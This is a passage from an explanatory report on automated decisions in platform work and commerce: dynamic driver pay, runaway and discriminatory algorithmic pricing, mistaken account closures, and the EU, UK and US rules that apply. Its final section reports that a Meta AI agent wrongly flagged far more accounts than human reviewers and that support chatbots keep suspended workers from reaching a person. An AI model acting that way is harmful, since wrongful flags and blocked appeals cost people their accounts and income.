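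Waiting time seems to explain much of the fall in hourly pay. Across all the drivers, and after inflation, pay per hour spent driving to or carrying passengers fell by about 3% in the year after the change, while pay per hour logged in and available for work fell by about 14%. A test that only recalculated pay for past trips would have missed most of the 14% fall.

Drivers also found pay harder to predict. In *The human price of dynamic pay*, a report for Britain's Trades Union Congress based on 11 workers' accounts, Sharp says workers can no longer tell how much a shift will pay. The Oxford data suggest that the worst of this unpredictability may be temporary. A statistical model trained on trips from 2022 predicted 2023 pay worse than guessing the average, but one trained on 2023 trips predicted 2024 pay well. The later model used more than 60 variables and many drivers' records, data that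 no single driver has.

### Does the offer depend on the driver?

Sharp also reports that platforms may offer different workers different rates for the same job, which leaves unions with no common rate to negotiate. Worker Info Exchange made a similar allegation against Uber in a collective claim filed in Amsterdam in September 2026. The Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm* reports that the claim covers about 241,000 drivers, who fear that the software pushes each driver's pay down to the least they will accept. TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* reports a claimed loss of £5,300 a year for a UK driver.

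Uber denies this. It says that neither a driver's behaviour nor a record of refusing trips affects the pay it offers, and that dynamic pricing lets it pay more for unattractive trips. Its chief executive once told investors that the company was focusing on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". That remark is hard to reconcile with the denial, although it may have referred to which trips Uber shows to which drivers.

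Someone with access to the software could test whether a driver's history affects pay by entering the same trip many times, changing only that history, and comparing the offers. The test should keep the driver's location fixed, because a longer journey to the passenger can justify higher pay. A platform could run this test before every release. It could also set a minimum rate per minute and per kilometre for all offers.

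### Deductions and withheld payouts

In the Ola case, automated deductions took money that a driver had already earned, and the Amsterdam court treated them as decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. According to the UK Human Rights Blog, Ola wanted the court to reject the drivers' requests for their data, or to grant them only with safeguards.

A wrong deduction can be too small to be worth challenging. A driver who earns €16 an hour and spends half an hour disputing a €4 deduction loses €8 of working time to recover €4. The platform can avoid this by putting the deduction on hold and telling the driver which trip it doubts. A circuit breaker should stop all deductions if their number suddenly doubles, because a mapping fault may be making genuine trips look invalid.

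Platforms can also withhold money by accident. In April 2020, Shipt workers reported that they were not receiving tips, and in October they were still asking the company to fix glitches in the app. Platforms could catch most faults of this kind by checking each day that the tips workers received equal the tips customers paid. If a platform withholds money because it suspects fraud, it should withhold only the disputed amount, and the software should release that amount after a few days unless a person decides otherwise.

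### Testing a new formula before release

Calacci and Pentland had to reconstruct the effect of Shipt's pay change from screenshots. A platform has records of every past job and both the old and new pay formulas, so it can calculate the effect on every worker before the change applies.

The platform can check a new pay formula by using it to recalculate the pay for every job completed over several past weeks, including busy and quiet ones.

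**Compare each worker's pay.** Suppose 1,000 workers each earn €500 a week, and the replay gives this result:

| Workers | Old weekly pay | New weekly pay | Total change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 700 | €500 | €530 | +€21,000 |
| 300 | €500 | €450 | −€15,000 |
| **All 1,000** | **€500** | **€506 on average** | **+€6,000** |

A change can raise average pay by 1.2% while three in ten workers lose a tenth of their income, so a company that looked only at the average could truthfully announce a pay rise.

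A platform can check a pay change against hourly minimums, but the result depends heavily on which hours count. From 2020 to 2024, the British Uber drivers averaged £29.46 an hour counting only time spent driving to or carrying passengers, but £15.98 counting waiting time too. At Shipt, Calacci and Pentland estimated that 35% of shifts paid less than the state minimum wage before tips. They measured a shift from the first delivery to the last, which may include breaks or work for other apps. A platform knows more exactly when workers are available and should count that time.

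A pay formula can disadvantage a group without using any data about it. For example, TaxiPoint reports that women often avoid night shifts on ride-hailing platforms for safety reasons, so moving pay from day to night would tend to cut their earnings. Platforms can look for such differences by comparing results by sex, age and area, if they hold those data. Ethnicity is harder to check in the EU because Article 7 of the Platform Work Directive forbids platforms from using automated systems to infer it from personal data. Independent researchers could instead ask workers to volunteer it.

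The platform should set a **stopping limit** before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to choose one that the formula passes. For example, it might refuse to release any formula that cuts pay by more than 3% for more than 5% of workers. The formula in the example fails this limit badly. With the same €6,000 a week, the platform could give the 700 workers about €8.50 each and cut nobody's pay.

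The limit should apply to the total change over a year as well as to each new version. Otherwise, ten cuts of 1% would each pass and together reduce pay by almost 10%. The Shipt researchers saw a possible sign of gradual cuts when the share of workers losing money rose to 60% in October 2020, though they did not know the cause.

**The platform can try the new formula on a few workers first.** A replay assumes that people would have done the same jobs and waited as long between them, and a trial can test this. The platform could move 100 randomly chosen workers to the new formula for a month, leave the rest on the old one, and compare hourly pay, including waiting time. It should pay each worker in the trial the higher of the two amounts. If 30 of the 100 would otherwise lose €50 a week, this costs €1,500 a week. Shipt tried its new formula in Kalamazoo, Michigan, while nearby Grand Rapids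 kept the old one, according to Gizmodo Australia. One Kalamazoo worker said the change had cut pay by 40% to 50%.

Even a good trial can miss effects that appear only when the new formula applies to every driver. If the formula pays more at night, the few extra drivers who work nights during a trial will hardly matter, but a full rollout could add a thousand and leave all of them waiting longer for jobs. The platform should therefore keep the old formula ready and return to it if hourly pay falls below the limit.

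If the formula underpays people, the platform can calculate the shortfall and pay it without waiting for claims. Outsiders find the shortfall much harder to calculate. *FareShare* (2025) describes a tool that helps labour organisers estimate the wages drivers lost through deactivation. Its developers tested the tool in a three-month deployment.

A platform may still want to change pay in a way that leaves some workers worse off, as Shipt did for heavy orders. It could then phase in the losses. Topping up the 300 workers' pay in full at first, then steadily reducing the payments to zero over 26 weeks, would give them half a year to adjust or leave. It would cost about €195,000, or 1.5% of the old pay bill for that period.

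### What the law requires beforehand

No law described here requires a replay test. The European Union's Platform Work Directive requires platforms to tell workers about changes to their working conditions before making them. It sets no minimum notice, so the week's notice that one Shipt worker received would probably be enough, and perhaps even a day's would be. Platforms also don't have to say how many people will lose money. According to Mondaq, they must inform and consult workers about significant changes. Workers can object during consultation, but they can't veto a change.

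Article 8 of the directive may prove more useful. It requires platforms to assess the risks of their automated systems to workers' data protection rights, ask workers for their views, and give the assessment to workers' representatives. Representatives could then ask for replay results, although the article does not entitle them to any. The directive's rights to an explanation and a review apply only after a decision. All these duties depend on national laws that most EU countries have yet to pass.

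Colorado requires ride-hailing companies to disclose more about drivers' pay and passengers' fares, and has enforced the rule since February 2025. Drivers also see the distance and direction of a trip before accepting it. *FairFare* (2025) describes a tool for pooling drivers' pay data, designed with a Colorado union that campaigned for such transparency. This information helps a driver judge an offer and a union spot a pay cut, but only once a new pay formula is in use.

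The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted the *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* on 12 June 2026. The treaty would require platforms to pay workers in full and on time, make only lawful deductions, and explain those deductions. Workers could request a review, with appropriate human involvement, if an automated decision left them unpaid. The treaty protects pay already due but does not require platforms to test or announce a lower rate for future jobs. It takes effect a year after two countries ratify it, so it cannot bind anyone before June 2027.

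Employees often have stronger protection, because an employer generally cannot cut agreed pay without consent and may have to follow a collective agreement. The trade union FNV wanted the Dutch collective agreement for taxi drivers to cover Uber drivers, but in January 2026 the Amsterdam appeal court declined to treat all of them as employees, according to Eurofound (2026), an EU agency that studies working conditions.

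Workers without these protections have to sue after they lose pay. Worker Info Exchange is asking the Amsterdam court for damages and an order to stop the alleged conduct, but it first has to prove its case. Law360's *Lyft To Pay $272.5M To Settle California Misclassification Suit* reports a settlement over claims that Lyft wrongly treated drivers as contractors and denied them wages and benefits. California sued in 2020, so drivers who lost wages that year have waited about six years for compensation.

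## How can an automated price be checked before a customer sees it?

A price may last only minutes before software replaces it, so most price checks have to be automatic, with people setting the limits in advance. A simple limit catches an absurd price, but it may miss a fare that would be normal on New Year's Eve and wrong during an emergency. It also can't catch a price that looks wrong only when compared with another customer's.

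### The $23 million textbook

In spring 2011, two sellers on Amazon each offered a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book, for more than a million dollars. Eisen, a biologist whose lab wanted a copy, watched the listings. He explains in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that each seller's program was basing its price on the other's.

Once a day, the program of a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by the same factor:

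0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

The prices rose about 27% a day, doubling roughly every three days. Eisen guesses that profnath wanted to be cheapest by a tiny margin, while bordeebook had no copy and would have had to buy one elsewhere to fill an order. Each seller's rule made sense on its own. Bordeebook's price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97. The climb from $134.97 to the peak would have taken about 51 rounds.

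A price ceiling in either program would have stopped the increases. With a $500 ceiling in bordeebook's program, bordeebook's price would have reached $500 in the sixth round and profnath's would have settled at $499.15. If profnath alone had used that ceiling, bordeebook's price would have stopped at $635.29.

The effect of a daily limit depends on what the software does with a price that exceeds it. Suppose bordeebook's program could raise the price by at most 10% a day. If it held any larger increase until a person approved it, the price would have stopped rising on the first day. If it reduced each larger increase to 10%, the book would still have cost about $17,400 after 51 days.

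The limit should also apply to the total change over a day, not to each update. Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon* points out that the programs seemed to check prices only once a day, which slowed the spiral. If they had reacted every minute, 51 rounds would have taken less than an hour.

### Penny prices and the Sydney siege

Automated prices can also fall far too low. On 12 December 2014, a fault in RepricerExpress, a program that sellers used to adjust their prices automatically, cut the prices of thousands of items on Amazon's UK marketplace to one penny for about an hour. Amazon cancelled most of the orders, but some goods had already left its warehouses. A seller who had paid £20 each for 100 of those goods would have lost about £2,000.

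A minimum price set at the seller's own cost would have blocked these prices, if the check worked independently of the faulty program. A marketplace could run that check itself by refusing any price below a minimum the seller has registered. Sellers sometimes want to clear stock at a loss, so they need a way to approve an exception.

Three days later, Uber's software was working correctly when it raised fares in Sydney. A gunman had taken hostages in a city-centre café, and a jump in requests from people trying to leave the area pushed fares to about four times their usual level, with a minimum of A$100. Uber first defended the increase as a way to attract drivers, then offered free rides out of the centre and refunded passengers who had paid the higher fares.

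A general price ceiling might not have helped, because a company could reasonably allow fares of four times the usual level on New Year's Eve. The missing information was that a siege was under way. Such cases call for an emergency freeze, which holds prices at or near their earlier level until the emergency ends.

### Different prices for the same groceries

Instacart, a US grocery delivery company, ran price tests that no limit on a single price would have caught. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes an investigation carried out with the magazine publisher Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union. Volunteers put the same 18 to 20 items in their Instacart carts at the same time and sent in screenshots without buying anything. They chose store pick-up where they could, to keep delivery costs from affecting the prices.

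The researchers ran five tests in September 2025, covering three Safeway and two Target stores. Of 437 participants, 193 sent data complete enough to use. The researchers found more than one price for 74% of the items. On those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. At one Safeway in Washington, D.C., a dozen eggs had five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. The price of a whole basket varied by about 7%. In Seattle, the same basket cost $114.34 for some shoppers and $123.93 for others.

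Groundwork Collaborative estimates that such differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year. This estimate is too high for most families because it applies the gap between expensive and cheap baskets to a whole year's groceries. A household would pay that much more than another only if it always saw the highest prices and the other always saw the lowest. If Instacart reassigned customers to prices at random, much of the difference would even out.

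The researchers found no link between prices and age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate link. If half of shoppers see a higher price, and a study splits 193 people into two equal groups, the share seeing the higher price must differ by about 14 percentage points between the groups before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The participants were also volunteers who were comfortable with technology, and the Safeway tests did not record shopping history.

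Instacart said that it assigned customers to prices at random, used no personal or demographic data, and ran the tests for only ten retailers. It acknowledged that consumer brands may use behavioural data to decide on discounts. It said that most customers saw the standard price. This can't be checked from the study because outsiders didn't know which price was standard, but only 8% of the Seattle shoppers saw the cheapest basket. Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart, which then acknowledged copying Target's public prices and adding a charge. Instacart announced on 22 December 2025 that it was ending the programme, according to the Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025).

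A smaller test in November 2025, with 88 volunteers and two products, had found similar variation at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts. Evidence about other companies is weaker. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) reports that a San Francisco news outlet found higher prices for New York hotel rooms when people browsed from the Bay Area than when they browsed from Phoenix. It also reports a whistleblower's allegation that a rideshare company charged more when a customer's phone battery was low. Better evidence may come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. In October 2026 it ordered nine companies, including Uber and Walmart, to answer questions about their use of personal data.

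### Which check would have caught which failure

| Check | Textbook, 2011 | Penny prices, 2014 | Sydney siege, 2014 | Instacart, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor or ceiling | Yes | Yes | Only if set low enough to block ordinary busy nights too | No |
| Daily limit on change | Yes, if it holds the price | Yes | Only if it also blocks ordinary surges | No |
| Emergency freeze | No | No | Yes | No |
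| Comparison across customers | No | No | No | Yes |

In July 2014, Uber agreed with New York's attorney general to cap its US fares during emergencies at the highest level of the previous 60 days, excluding the three most expensive days. But software can't apply such a cap until someone has flagged the emergency, and an official declaration may come hours too late.

A platform could act sooner by capping fares automatically whenever requests jump in a small area where it knows of no scheduled event. This would exclude concerts and football matches, which are planned in advance, but still cover a siege. Staff could lift the cap within minutes if the cause was harmless. While the cap was in place, the platform could pay drivers extra from its own funds to keep cars available. If 1,000 passengers took trips that normally cost A$25, paying drivers as if each fare were A$100 would cost at most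 A$75,000. In a siege, the platform should direct those drivers to streets that the police consider safe.

A platform can compare prices across customers by adapting the test for drivers' pay offers, using accounts that differ only in, say, home address or phone battery level. One pair of accounts isn't enough, because a random price test could also show them different prices. With 10,000 accounts in each group, the platform could detect a difference as small as about 1.4 percentage points in the share shown a higher price, which is a tenth of the smallest difference the Instacart study could have detected.

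### Approving rules instead of prices

A company could pay staff to look at every order, but the money would be wasted. A reviewer who sees eggs at $4.79 has no reason to object without knowing that someone else is paying $3.99 for the same eggs. Instacart handled nearly 300 million orders in 2024, so spending ten seconds on each would occupy about 460 full-time employees. Ride fares could also be out of date before anyone approved them.

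People can do more by approving the rule that produces the prices. Amazon sellers already write such rules, for example to stay $1 below their rivals (Hern, 2012, *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies*). Whoever approves a rule should see the formula, the data it uses, the lowest and highest prices it allows, and what happens when a price reaches either limit.

Reading the rule may not be enough, though. "Charge 27% more than the cheapest rival" sounds harmless, and neither bookseller had any reason to know the other's formula. A short simulation against a rival that undercuts by 0.17% would have shown the price doubling every three days. Because undercutting is common, the seller could have included such a rival in a standard set of tests.

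### What dynamic pricing achieves

There is some evidence that higher fares help match drivers to passengers. When a technical fault switched off Uber's surge pricing in New York for 26 minutes early on New Year's Day 2015, fewer than a quarter of requests ended in a trip, according to a study by Uber's own economists and an academic colleague. A low fare is little use to someone who can't get a car. But high fares also favour people with more money, who don't always have the most urgent reason to travel, and this matters most when people are fleeing danger.

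These benefits come from prices that follow demand. A platform can keep them without charging two people different amounts for the same trip at the same moment, so it can check strictly for such differences. Price ceilings need more care, because a ceiling below the usual price on a busy night would leave passengers without cars every weekend. Retailers also learn from price tests, but they could vary prices between stores or weeks, so that everyone shopping in one store on one day pays the same.

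### What the law requires

An automated price based on personal data can fall under Article 22 of the GDPR if its effect is serious enough. The EU guidelines on the article give the example of prices high enough to effectively bar someone from a good or service. An extra 80 cents for eggs is very unlikely to qualify. A surge fare that everyone in the same street would pay is also unlikely to, because it doesn't depend on who the customer is. Even a price that qualifies may take effect without human review under the contract exception.

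A separate EU rule covers smaller price differences. Since May 2022, online sellers have had to tell consumers before a purchase if automated decision-making personalised the price. They do not have to say which data they used or whether personalisation raised the price, and prices that only follow demand are exempt. The directive containing this rule excludes most passenger transport, so the rule probably does not apply to ride-hailing fares.

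Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 349-A*, a company that uses a customer's personal data to set a price must display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" next to it. Insurers and many financial companies are exempt, as are ride fares that use location only to calculate distance and time. The attorney general must send a warning before a court can impose a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation. The Fashion Law's *Algorithmic Pricing on Notice* reports that a First Amendment challenge delayed enforcement until a federal court found the required wording "plainly factual". The law took effect on 10 November 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Law Requiring Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Goes Into Effect* (2025).

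If Instacart's description of its tests is accurate, New York's notice requirement would not have applied to them, because random assignment uses no personal data. Someone could argue that assigning prices by account number does use such data, but a court would have to decide that.

Emergency laws limit the price itself. In California, after an emergency is declared, sellers of essentials such as food, fuel and transport generally may not raise prices by more than 10% unless their own costs have risen. A platform can program this limit as a ceiling, but needs to do so in advance because an automated system could break the law thousands of times before anyone at the company has read the declaration.

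#### The rules of 2026

Several US states and cities went beyond requiring disclosure in 2026 and banned surveillance pricing, their term for using personal data to charge people different prices. New Jersey's July law covers groceries and applies to data collected online or by sensors and cameras in shops, according to MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026). The state also barred shops from introducing new electronic shelf labels for a year, as PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026) reports. Smalley writes that Connecticut and Maryland have similar bans and that Seattle's was signed in October.

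New York City's council passed a bill banning surveillance pricing by 44 votes to 5 on 12 November. *New York City's surveillance pricing ban bill and the FTC's draft policy* (2026), an explainer by the anoni.net community, says the bill was still awaiting the mayor's signature two days later and would apply a year after becoming law. The bill would not ban ordinary surge pricing, because location data that customers provide for calculating trip fees or measuring local demand does not count as personal data. Loyalty schemes and discounts for groups such as veterans would also remain legal under certain conditions. Customers could ask which data a business considered in setting a price, but only after seeing the price.

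The FTC prefers that companies disclose personalised pricing. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, says the agency lacks the power to ban the practice in all circumstances (Durbin, 2026, *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing*). Under the draft policy it published in August, companies would have to say that a price is personalised and what types of data they used. In one of the draft's examples, a rideshare company charges more for a trip to a medical facility when data suggest an emergency. A notice would do little to help that passenger, who can't easily shop around.

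The Business Council of New York State argues that a state ban on surveillance pricing, which lawmakers passed in June, would also block discounts, but the attorney general's office disputes that reading of the bill (Clark, 2026, *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing*). The governor had not decided by 19 November whether to sign it. The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit organisation, likewise told the FTC that many retailers personalise prices to lower them, and suggested comparing each price with the retailer's real baseline.

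Software could make that comparison before showing the price by calculating it with and without the customer's data, then displaying the lower result. The New York City bill would still prohibit many of the resulting discounts, but in places that only require disclosure, this check would stop a company from using someone's data to charge them more. The company could evade it by raising the baseline and giving nearly everyone a "discount". In the Instacart study, every shopper at one Safeway saw ketchup at $4.99, but with "original" prices ranging from $5.29 to $5.59. An auditor would therefore need to check how many customers had paid the baseline price.

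## What protects customers and sellers from mistaken account closure?

Most protection for customers and sellers begins after a platform has closed the account. The main exception in EU law is that platforms must usually give businesses that sell through them 30 days' notice before ending their service altogether. Platforms can skip this notice in many fraud cases, and the European Commission has proposed repealing the rule. Ordinary customers have no general right to such notice.

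### Customers and creators who lost their accounts

In mid-2025, many Instagram and Facebook users complained that Meta had wrongly banned them, often for alleged child sexual exploitation. More than 100 people contacted the BBC, and over 27,000 signed a petition blaming Meta's automated moderation. Meta restored several accounts after the BBC asked about them. It admitted a technical error affecting some Facebook groups but denied a wider problem with individual accounts. In South Korea, the chair of a parliamentary committee said Meta had acknowledged that it might have suspended some users there by mistake.

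A petition can't show the error rate, because some signatories may have broken the rules and many wronged users never sign. But Meta closed so many accounts that even a low error rate would matter. In July 2025, it said it had removed about 135,000 Instagram accounts for sexualised behaviour towards accounts featuring children, and another 500,000 accounts linked to them. If 1% of those closures were mistaken, Meta wrongly removed more than 6,000 accounts.

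Closing linked accounts makes it harder for a banned person to return, but a false link can penalize someone who had nothing to do with the original violation. In November 2025, YouTube removed the channel of Enderman, a technology creator with more than 350,000 subscribers, over a supposed connection to a banned channel in Japan. The creator denied any connection, and YouTube later restored the channel.

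Customers can also lose far more than the service in dispute. In December 2025, Apple locked the account of Paris Buttfield-Addison, a technology writer in Australia, after a problem with a $500 gift card bought from a shop. The account held years of photos and purchases. Apple restored it after the case attracted wide publicity that most customers can't count on.

### Sellers whose money is frozen

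Closing a seller's account stops future sales, and the platform may also keep money from past ones. In a 2022 lawsuit in California, three users accused the payment company PayPal of freezing their accounts and taking their balances without a proper explanation. One of them, Lena Evans, said PayPal took $26,984 six months after freezing her account.

Platforms have a good reason to withhold some of a seller's money, because a dishonest seller can take hundreds of orders, withdraw the proceeds and send nothing, leaving the platform to refund the buyers. But platforms can withhold far more than they need. In 2023, the craft marketplace Etsy withheld 75% of some British sellers' takings for 45 days, even though their shops stayed open.

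Suppose a seller takes €1,000 a day and refunds 5% of sales. A reserve like Etsy's would grow to €33,750, or 15 times the €2,250 in refunds expected over 45 days. The platform could instead hold each payment until delivery. If parcels take five days to arrive, it would hold about €5,000, enough to refund every buyer still waiting for a parcel. The seller could use the rest to pay suppliers.

### What the appeal figures show

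The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online content, has applied in full since February 2024. According to the European Commission, users in the EU challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in roughly the first two years, and the platforms reversed about 30% of them. These figures combine decisions on posts and accounts, so they don't show how often platforms reversed account closures. A separate rate for closures would still leave out users who never appealed.

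Users can also take a dispute to an independent body certified under the DSA. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. They overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. This overall figure again combines disputes about accounts and posts.

Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, reported in September 2025 that it had issued more than 1,500 decisions and that users had won more than three quarters of them. Some of those wins were default decisions, which the centre makes in the user's favour when a platform doesn't supply the disputed material. In those cases, the platform's original decision may still have been right.

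Default wins can greatly raise the share of disputes that users win. Suppose a body decides 1,000 disputes and users win 750 (75%), including 400 by default. Users won only 350 of the 600 cases the body examined, or 58%. Account disputes may be especially prone to defaults because a reviewer may need months of account history rather than one post.

### What the rules require, and when

The DSA requires a platform to give reasons when it suspends or closes an account because of illegal content or a breach of its terms. The platform must give the user these reasons by the time the restriction starts, but it need not wait for a reply before acting. It must state the facts behind the decision and whether it used automation.

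The user then has at least six months to complain for free. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint. Automated tools, including AI agents, may help with the decision but may not make it alone. Micro and small platforms are generally exempt from the complaint rules. An outside dispute body normally has 90 days to decide, and the platform doesn't have to follow its decision.

A right to complain does little to protect users who can't submit evidence. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook's and Instagram's appeal systems broke the DSA because they did not let users explain their side or attach supporting documents. In such a system, a parent accused over a medical photograph could not send a doctor's letter.

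The DSA requires a warning in one situation, before a platform suspends a user for frequently posting manifestly illegal content. Platforms must suspend such users, but only for a reasonable period. The DSA's preamble leaves platforms free to set stricter rules for serious crimes such as child sexual abuse. The warning requirement therefore gives less protection to someone whom software mistakes for a child abuser than to someone who repeatedly posts pirated films.

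The Platform-to-Business (P2B) Regulation has protected sellers in the EU who reach consumers through an online intermediary since July 2020. The intermediary must give a seller its reasons at least 30 days before ending the seller's whole service. If it restricts only individual products, it can give its reasons as late as when the restriction starts. An intermediary could therefore try to avoid the 30-day notice by suspending every product separately, which would stop the seller's income just as quickly.

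The platform can also end the service without the 30 days' notice if another law requires faster action, if it has an imperative reason under national law, or if it can show that the seller repeatedly broke its terms. The preamble mentions fraud, counterfeiting and unsafe products as possible grounds. The exception for repeated breaches is risky when software counts the breaches. A seller who ignores three small but mistaken penalties may later look like a repeat offender, so a person should check the earlier penalties before the platform relies on them.

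For most contracts made since 28 April 2026, UK payment companies must give 90 days' notice and specific reasons before closing an account. Exceptions include suspected serious crime. EU law generally requires two months' notice. These rules protect sellers' accounts with a payment company, but not their shop on a marketplace. They also don't guarantee access to the balance during the notice period, and larger businesses can agree to weaker terms.

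| Action | Required beforehand | Available afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ending a seller's whole service under the P2B Regulation | 30 days' notice and reasons, unless an exception applies | Complaint to the platform, then mediation |
| Restricting a seller's individual products under the P2B Regulation | Reasons by the time the restriction starts | Complaint to the platform, then mediation |
| Closing an account over content or a breach of terms under the DSA | Reasons by the time the closure starts | Complaint with staff involvement, then an outside dispute body |
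| Suspending a user for frequent, manifestly illegal content under the DSA | A warning | Complaint with staff involvement, then an outside dispute body |
| Closing a newer UK payment account | Usually 90 days' notice and reasons | Complaint to the company, then usually the Financial Ombudsman Service |

Customers whose cases fall outside these rules may still be able to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR. Losing an account that holds someone's email and family photographs might be serious enough to qualify, but losing a rarely used shopping account probably would not.

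### The proposed repeal of the sellers' rules

The Commission originally proposed repealing the whole P2B Regulation through the Digital Omnibus, the package that would also change Article 22. It argues that the DSA and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms, already cover most of the regulation's aims and rules. It proposed keeping a few provisions, including those on notice and complaints, until the end of 2032.

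If a marketplace closes a shop for selling counterfeits, both the DSA and the P2B Regulation require it to explain why and consider a complaint. But the DSA has no equivalent of the P2B Regulation's 30 days' notice. Austria, Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands argued in an informal discussion paper, *Non-paper on the repeal of the P2B Regulation in the Digital omnibus*, that without this notice sellers could not challenge a closure before it took effect.

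According to the paper, full repeal would leave other gaps. The DSA's complaint system covers disputes about illegal content or a platform's terms, while the P2B system also covers technical problems. A seller whose products disappear from search results because of a software fault might therefore lose the right to complain. Repeal would also change enforcement. National authorities can now act for sellers in their own country, whereas under the DSA the main responsibility usually lies with the country where the platform is based. The four governments accept that lawmakers should remove real duplication, but think full repeal would save little.

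Repealing the P2B Regulation could also create problems in other laws. Göhsl (2026) points out in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* that the Digital Markets Act borrows definitions from the P2B Regulation, including that of search engines. If the P2B complaint rules expired while the Platform Work Directive still excluded business users from its review rights, a self-employed electrician who finds customers through an app could be left with neither kind of review. The DSA would help only if the dispute concerned content or the app's terms.

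National governments have moved far from the Commission's plan. In April 2026, a compromise text from the Council of the EU kept several of the rules indefinitely but still ended those on notice and complaints after 2032. The Council's May draft dropped that end date. Its June note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), kept this compromise and added a review of the remaining rules every three years.

| P2B rule | Commission's proposal | Council's draft by June 2026 |
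|---|---|---|
| 30 days' notice before ending a seller's service | Ends after 2032 | Stays |
| Internal complaint system | Ends after 2032 | Stays |
| Notice of changed terms, usually at least 15 days | Ends at once | Stays |
| Disclosure of how the platform ranks sellers or favours its own products | Ends at once | Stays |
| Disclosure of limits on offering better deals elsewhere | Ends at once | Ends at once |
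| Mediation, and lawsuits by sellers' associations | Ends at once | Ends at once |

Under the Council's version, sellers would still have the time to contest a closure but would lose some of the ways to do so. Mediation can cost less than a lawsuit, and an association can sue over a practice that harms many sellers, even if none is harmed enough to go to court alone. The DSA's dispute bodies could replace some of this mediation, but not in disputes about technical faults or unpaid balances.

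The negotiating position that governments adopted in October could treat sellers differently from how the June draft does. Svenskt Näringsliv reported in early December that work on the package had paused in the European Parliament because the largest group, the EPP, was split. The current P2B Regulation applies in full until the governments and Parliament agree on a new text.

### When a platform should not wait

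When child abuse is suspected, waiting can do far more harm than closing an account by mistake. An abuser with a working account can contact another child or share more images within minutes. Reviewing every flag before acting would be too slow if the account kept all its functions during the review.

The strength of the evidence still matters. Some software compares an upload with a database of known abuse images, and a close match is usually strong evidence about the image. Other software is designed to recognise new abuse images, which is much harder because the same picture can be innocent in one setting and criminal in another.

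The New York Times reported in 2022 on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his young son's swollen groin for a doctor. Google flagged the photographs, closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and found no crime, but Google refused to restore the account. Google said its staff review such material, so human review alone did not prevent the mistake. The reviewers needed the medical context, and the police finding should have led Google to reconsider.

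Under a safer procedure, the platform would immediately block the suspect image, messages to other users and new uploads, and make any report the law requires. US law obliges platforms to report apparent child sexual abuse material, but this duty doesn't require them to delete the person's whole account. The platform could preserve the person's email and photographs while staff examined the case and asked for an explanation. If it can't separate dangerous functions from harmless ones, it should suspend the account at once and review it within hours.

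Platforms usually have more time to review a suspected fraud case before closing the account, because they can often limit the loss without ending the service. They can stop new orders to a suspected seller and hold payments for undelivered goods while the seller sends invoices or tracking numbers. They still need to act faster when an account has been stolen.

Platforms already use some penalties short of closing an account. YouTube normally starts with a warning. A later violation leads to a one-week ban on uploading, a second within 90 days to a two-week ban, and a third to removal of the channel. YouTube still closes channels immediately for severe abuse. Marketplaces can remove one suspect product instead of closing the whole shop, which the P2B Regulation's preamble encourages where it is reasonable and technically feasible.

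Mistaken penalties can add up for creators, as they can for sellers. A creator who doesn't appeal a mistaken one-week upload ban because it seems too much trouble is closer to losing the channel, so a reviewer should check all three violations before the platform removes the channel.

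## Do AI agents make these harms worse?

No published study seems to show whether AI agents wrongly suspend more people than fixed rules or human reviewers do. In the closest comparison, from Meta, the company's agent wrongly flagged far more accounts than human reviewers did, but it also found many more of the accounts that had a problem.

### Where agents already act

Meta uses an agent to look for business advertising accounts that attackers have taken over to run fraudulent advertisements. The agent gathers evidence, such as the age of a linked website or an unusual payment pattern, and a set of learned rules then produces the verdict automatically (Palma, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery*).

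In other systems the agent is closer to an adviser. In *Reviewing the Reviewer*, Du, Li and Huang (2026) describe a system for sellers' appeals on a large online marketplace. After a first reviewer rejects an appeal, the system recommends approving it, rejecting it or asking for more evidence. They call it a decision support tool, which suggests that staff still make the final decision.

Both papers come from employees of companies with an interest in the results (Li and Huang are at Amazon), but they report error rates, which company announcements usually don't. In February 2025, Lyft said that an assistant built on Anthropic's Claude had cut the average time to resolve customer service requests by 87%, a figure that doesn't measure how many of the answers were right. Fini, which sells support agents to ride-hailing and delivery marketplaces, advertises 99% accuracy without saying what it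 counts as accurate.

There seems to be no public account of an agent deciding workers' pay disputes. Suspended workers more often complain that software keeps them from reaching a person, which the Action Center on Race and the Economy calls "chatbot hell". Even a chatbot with no power over accounts can prolong a wrongful suspension if the driver can't get through to a person.

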